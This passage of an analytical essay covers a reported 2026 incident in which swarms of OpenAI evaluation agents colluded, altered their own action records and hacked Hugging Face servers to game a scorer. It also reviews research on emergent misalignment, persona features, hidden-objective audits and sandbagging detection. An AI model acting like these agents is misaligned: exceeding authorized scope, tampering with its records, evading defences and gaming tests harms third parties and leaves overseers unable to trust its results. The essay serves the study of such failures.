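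The agents organized this work in some detail. One agent with a large budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work from it, sometimes through intermediaries. The agents had conventions for reserving a task, pausing others and vetoing a plan. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and a few of these experiments ended the run of the agent that volunteered. At least 96 agents altered the record of their own actions, though METR found only small tests of this technique.

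The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code there. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined the attack, and METR counts about 700 participants.

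Most of the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's assistants examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and getting solutions or transcripts for about 30. The two motives often overlapped, and METR had no time to check the classifications closely.

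Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

METR notes that agents had already been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and in early July OpenAI had replaced the software store after agents gained administrator access to it. The agents it launched on 7 July then built new boards on the replacement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

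### What counts as the system

The ten agents in the hospital were clearly one system, because somebody had assembled them to produce one order. Nobody assembled the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the boundary of that system can be drawn in several places.

The narrowest option is to consider a single agent. Each agent had its own task and budget, and OpenAI meant to score each one separately. But one agent's conduct is hard to explain without the others, because many joined an attack they had not thought of, after another agent found the credentials and method that made it possible.

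If the output is the intrusion, the natural system to consider is the swarm, which includes the agents that took part and the board they worked through. Christiano suggested that several agents can be trying to do one thing together if they have reached an efficient compromise. These agents came fairly close to such a compromise. They shared a goal and divided the work, but they also duplicated effort and sometimes got in one another's way.

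Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it, so the swarm doesn't look like a team of nine honest agents and one intruder. Nobody has tested whether removing one culprit would have prevented the attack, but it probably wouldn't have, just as one contributor could disappear from Chidichimo's redundant conversations without changing the result much. Agents had set up a different board five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board didn't know about it. Another agent quickly reproduced the method for reading Hugging Face's files.

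The system can also be defined more broadly to include the scaffold, which includes the shared store, the impossible tasks and the reduced safeguards. None of these had a goal of its own, but they influenced which agents went wrong. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the main board. The others ran in the same evaluation and may have stayed off the board only because they weren't given an impossible task or didn't happen to find it. This fits Dai's observation that alignment depends on the situation as well as the system.

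If the scaffold counts as part of the system, one could call the whole evaluation well-meaning, since it was meant to measure hacking ability so that OpenAI would know what its models could do. The attackers would then be hostile parts of a benign but badly secured system, like the embezzler in the director's hospital. That may be a fair description of OpenAI, but it doesn't reduce the harm to Hugging Face. It is better to judge the swarm, because nearly all the planning that led to the intrusion took place there. The scaffold is still easier to repair, since OpenAI can separate its agents' software stores faster than it can retrain its models.

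### Whether the agents were working against people

Early accounts stressed that the agents meant no harm. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI saying that the models had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's findings partly support this. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, and METR found no sign that their goal was to damage Hugging Face.

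But a part can be hostile without ill will if it has a conflicting goal. OpenAI wanted to know which tasks its models could solve by the permitted method, and the instructions stated this. The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they believed they couldn't solve that way. If they had succeeded, the scores would have misled the people who relied on them. This conflict existed before the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents overrode the company's interests to obtain information.

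The agents also knew that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that the user had authorized only the target server. Another admitted that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Under Christiano's definition of alignment, an assistant can misunderstand what its operator wants and still be aligned. That exception is hard to apply here, because these agents understood at least that the operator had not authorized the attack.

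The agents also adapted to obstacles, as a hostile part does, unlike a merely faulty one. When Hugging Face's defences rejected their connections or uploads, they looked for versions that would get through. After Hugging Face revoked their access, only some agents looked for replacement credentials, while others mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and waited.

In Christiano's terms this was a malign failure, but milder than the cases that worried him most. The agents' goal was to pass a test, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Training may also have contributed. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

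### The agents that did not join

About 500 of the agents that used the board took no part in the attack, but most of them shouldn't count as objectors. Some may have stopped running before it began. The 533 agents already on the board are a better group to look at, and at most about 50 of them stayed out. METR doesn't say why most of these stayed out.

It does describe one clear refusal, by an agent that noticed another uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. A few others took part in the attack but rejected particular steps. One had credentials that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to do either, but it kept using its stolen access. Another agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher through a hacked account. The agent that vetoed this as social engineering was apparently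 the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

These cases show that copies of one model can behave differently. In the extreme case of the 1,000-agent calculation, the copies were either all honest or all hostile. The July agents were closer to that extreme than to acting independently, since over 90% made the same choice, but at least one reached the opposite conclusion from similar evidence.

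The refusal didn't help Hugging Face, because the agent only stopped its own work. It resembles the consultants that refused in Shen and colleagues' experiment, whose teammates worked around them. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, while others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Several posted their concerns on the board instead, which meant telling the other attackers.

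A large team could make much better use of rare objectors. Suppose each of 533 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting an attack to a person. The chance of at least one report would be

$$1 - 0.99^{533} \approx 99.5\%.$$

A big team is likely to include a hostile agent because it has so many members, and for the same reason it is likely to include an honest one that would report what it saw. The copies' choices are correlated, so the true chance of a report would be lower than if each agent chose independently. People would also have to deal with false alarms, including some that hostile agents raise on purpose. But a single report on the morning of 11 July could have reached OpenAI hours before any agent was running code on Hugging Face's servers.

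## Whether a hostile part can be found and removed

Anyone at OpenAI who received such a report would still have had to decide what to repair. Developers can disconnect one agent from a team and see how the others behave, but it is harder to remove part of a single trained network. If they can remove whatever causes the network's misconduct and the rest stays helpful, "a benign system with a defect" is a fair description. That description doesn't fit if the same machinery produces both the help and the harm, because removing the harm would also remove the help.

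Suppose the hospital's engineers try to delete the planner's preference for control over purchasing. The pharmacist should check that the self-serving contracts stop and that the orders are as good as before, since the engineers could have stopped the contracts by damaging the planner. She should also check that the preference doesn't return the next time somebody trains the planner.

### Bad car advice and bank robbery

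In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the finished model further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause inside the model.

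Wang and colleagues wrote bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on car maintenance gave suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Bad behavior also spread to unrelated questions in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the only training signal was a score that rewarded bad answers. Because a score carries so little information, the researchers suspect that training drew on something the model already contained. Some of the o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

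To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into millions of features. Each feature is a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that can be more or less present in the activity. They picked the 1,000 features that had strengthened most during the bad training and tested each by steering, which means changing the activity $h$ to

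$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push.

The most influential feature responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misconduct. Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning, strengthening when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the researchers' tests showed any misconduct.

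Retraining on about 120 examples of correct code was enough to reduce the insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and retraining on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to normal levels by the end of retraining. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on correct code. The health advice may have suppressed the broad misconduct without undoing what the model had learned from the insecure code.

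A follow-up post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that training on bad advice had weakened. The one that weakened most is normally very active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misaligned answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while incoherent answers also stayed below 1%. But weakening such features in a healthy model often caused little misbehavior. They seem to protect against the misconduct that the toxic persona drives. So part of what went wrong in these models was the loss of this protection, which a developer can't restore by removing a part of the model.

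### How well the result holds up

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the opposite direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

Other researchers doubt that the effect is common or stable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Developers could usually avoid it by stopping training early and still keep over 90% of the models' performance on the task. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), both the misalignment and its reversal depend heavily on superficial properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, but after the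 researchers evened out the superficial differences in the data, they could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly. A quick recovery like the one at OpenAI may therefore be partly due to the format of the examples.

### Blocking the features during training

The most direct test of separability is to stop the harmful features from growing and see what else changes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They identified 20 features that could both cause and repair misconduct, then added a penalty to the training. For a feature $k$ that strengthens with misconduct, the penalty is

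$$\lambda \max\left(0,\ z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's current activity, $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original model and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Features that weaken with misconduct get the reverse penalty. Training can therefore change anything it likes except by pushing these 20 features in the harmful direction.

Averaged over six subjects, the penalty cut broad misconduct by 93%, while the models' performance on the task they were learning fell by only about 4%. That task was itself harmful, either giving bad advice or writing vulnerable code, so the experiment separated broad misconduct from narrow misconduct, not harmful behavior from helpful behavior.

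The separation also didn't last. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, the misconduct gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It still returned when they froze all the layers after the one containing the blocked features. They then searched the same layer again and found new features that could steer the model towards misconduct. Blocking these along with the original 20 kept the rate of misconduct lower. The original 20 were evidently the easiest route to misconduct but not the only one.

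In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified a small set of persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any bad training. The model read the same replies twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious, and the directions came from the difference in its activity. Removing them throughout training cut broad misconduct from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But removing the persona directions also kept the model from learning the narrow bad advice. Three attempts to edit the model's weights after training left the disposition to broad misconduct in place.

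Nadaf removed whole directions, whereas the penalty in *BLOCK-EM* only limited movement one way along each feature. This may be why his method lost the narrow behaviour and the *BLOCK-EM* penalty kept it. His results come from a single model, but they fit Christiano's argument that a malign failure has to reuse machinery the network already had. A model needs some representation of reckless speakers to write a novel or recognize a swindler, so removing it completely might also damage those abilities.

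### Retraining and what survives it

Developers could leave the features alone and retrain the whole model on good examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested many combinations of bad and good training data on three open models, and retraining left little misconduct in most cases. However, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a few steps of malicious training can fully restore the misconduct in a model that good training had realigned.

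Some misconduct can also persist after the bad training ends. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model passed the standard tests. But when asked to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure code in its training, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that cue.

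Mixing good and bad data in a single round of training hid much more of the misalignment. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding cue. In another experiment, the model learned from recipes that contained poison only if they also contained fish or seafood. It then answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

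This makes it hard to retest a repaired model. At a rate of 0.41%, a tester who knows the cue needs about 730 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If the tester doesn't know the cue and only one question in 500 contains it, the number rises to about 365,000. The hospital's engineers would therefore need to know what data the planner was trained on, as well as how it behaves now.

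### Audits for hidden objectives

In all these experiments, researchers knew what kind of misconduct they were looking for. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find a problem they didn't know about. The researchers trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training was scored, known as reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

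Human teams can play this game only once per model, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger version for an AI investigator. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator could chat with a model and then make ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% with the most useful tool, which used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was 22%.

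Tools that look inside the network helped with some models, but the best tools worked from outside. One tool that pushed models towards honesty made the investigator less successful because it often produced false confessions. The investigator only had to guess the behaviour correctly, without finding what caused it in the network or showing that the cause could be removed.

It may be easier to remove a hidden behaviour than to detect it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that deliberately underperform in tests. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify those two. The second team at first classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three normal models. When it was allowed to retrain the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct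 answer to the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

The researchers advise developers to do this training routinely for now, without waiting to find out whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Their models underperformed because they followed a planted rule, and the researchers caution that a model with its own reasons might be harder to fix. Training on tasks different from those in the test didn't help.

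A newer method uses the speed of learning as evidence. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that has to learn it from nothing. They measure

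$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour after training a fraction of the weights}}{\text{behaviour after training all of them}}.$$

Kane and colleagues tested the method on five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. Ten prompting techniques couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls, but the method distinguished all five. It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5% of the weights free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two behaviours the model wasn't known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. An auditor doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour but must already suspect the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

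### Optimizers, characters and directions

None of these studies identified an inner optimizer. The features that OpenAI, *BLOCK-EM* and Nadaf worked with are directions in a network's activity. A direction changes which outputs the rest of the network selects, but it doesn't select any itself, so it can't work against anyone on its own.

Wang and colleagues interpret their strongest feature as a character that the model can play. This is reasonable because the feature responds to a particular type of speaker and produces that speaker's style. But Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. After such training, models from four families gave more extreme, all-or-nothing answers when playing various roles, and answered the same question less consistently within a single role.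 If this damage explains much of the harmful behavior, developers may be dealing with several poorly separated characters rather than one distinct hostile character.

A character could be hostile if the model, while playing it, chose words for their effect on people. A suggestion to rob a bank is harmful, but the model may only have been producing what such a character would say, not trying to get the user arrested. The misaligned models also showed no sign of resisting correction. Wang and colleagues found more worrying cases after training models to cheat on real coding problems. Those models didn't become broadly malicious, but they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

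The audits come closer to testing for hostile parts because their designers deliberately planted goals or concealment in the models. The reward-hacking model had an objective that conflicted with its developers' and had learned to hide it. One behaviour planted in *AuditBench* was steering conversations so that users became emotionally attached. This works against users if the model chooses its replies to produce that effect, but the tests measured only what the models said, and nobody checked whether they compared possible replies as the Sokoban network compared paths. The underperforming models misled their testers by following a rule, and the motive for it came from the people who had trained them.

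Emergent misalignment therefore only partly fits the description "a benign system with a defect." Developers can measure the cause of the misconduct and turn it down. But the misconduct isn't separate from the rest of the network, since it draws on abilities the network uses for other things and can return by other routes when developers block the first ones.

### Remove, retrain or withdraw

The rival views seem to imply different responses from developers. Someone who considers the hospital's assistant benign would want the engineers to suppress the planner's preference and retest. Someone who holds the strict view would want them to train a new planner, and someone who considers the whole assistant malign would stop using it.

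In practice, the facts may settle the choice before anyone agrees on a verdict. Suppose the assistant prevents 20 serious shortages a year compared with ordering by hand, and a planner that still had its preference would cause 200 before anyone caught it. Let $q$ be the chance that the preference survived the repair. Keeping the assistant is worthwhile on average if

$$20 - 200q > 0,$$

so $q$ must be below 10%. If the pharmacist approves every long contract herself and this limits the damage to 40 shortages, $q$ can be as high as 50%. Her approval reduces the planner's control without changing what it prefers.

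A clean audit is weaker evidence when a model is good at concealing its preferences. Suppose the engineers put $q$ at 15% before the audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it would detect a surviving preference 58% of the time, a clean result lowers $q$ to about 7%, and the hospital can keep the assistant. If it would detect the preference only 22% of the time, as with the hardest models in *AuditBench*, $q$ is still about 12%, and the hospital should withdraw the assistant or limit what it can do. Repeating the same audit may not help, since it could miss the same thing every time.

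The chance of recurrence matters most when the hospital plans to keep training the planner. A repair that holds for a year may fail after the next round of training, as blocking features did in *BLOCK-EM*. If the problem keeps coming back, even engineers who are sure the assistant means well would do better to retrain from a version that never had the problem. If they have no such version, they would do better to stop using the planner for large orders.

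Two people who agree about control, concealment and recurrence can therefore recommend the same action even if they disagree about whether the assistant is malign. When those facts are missing, calling the planner malign can still affect the decision, because someone who calls it that is partly predicting that it will adapt to the repair and behave well in the retest. An engineer who expects this will demand more evidence before switching the planner back on than one who expects an ordinary fault. But the engineer can make this prediction, and the hospital can test it, without using the word "malign".
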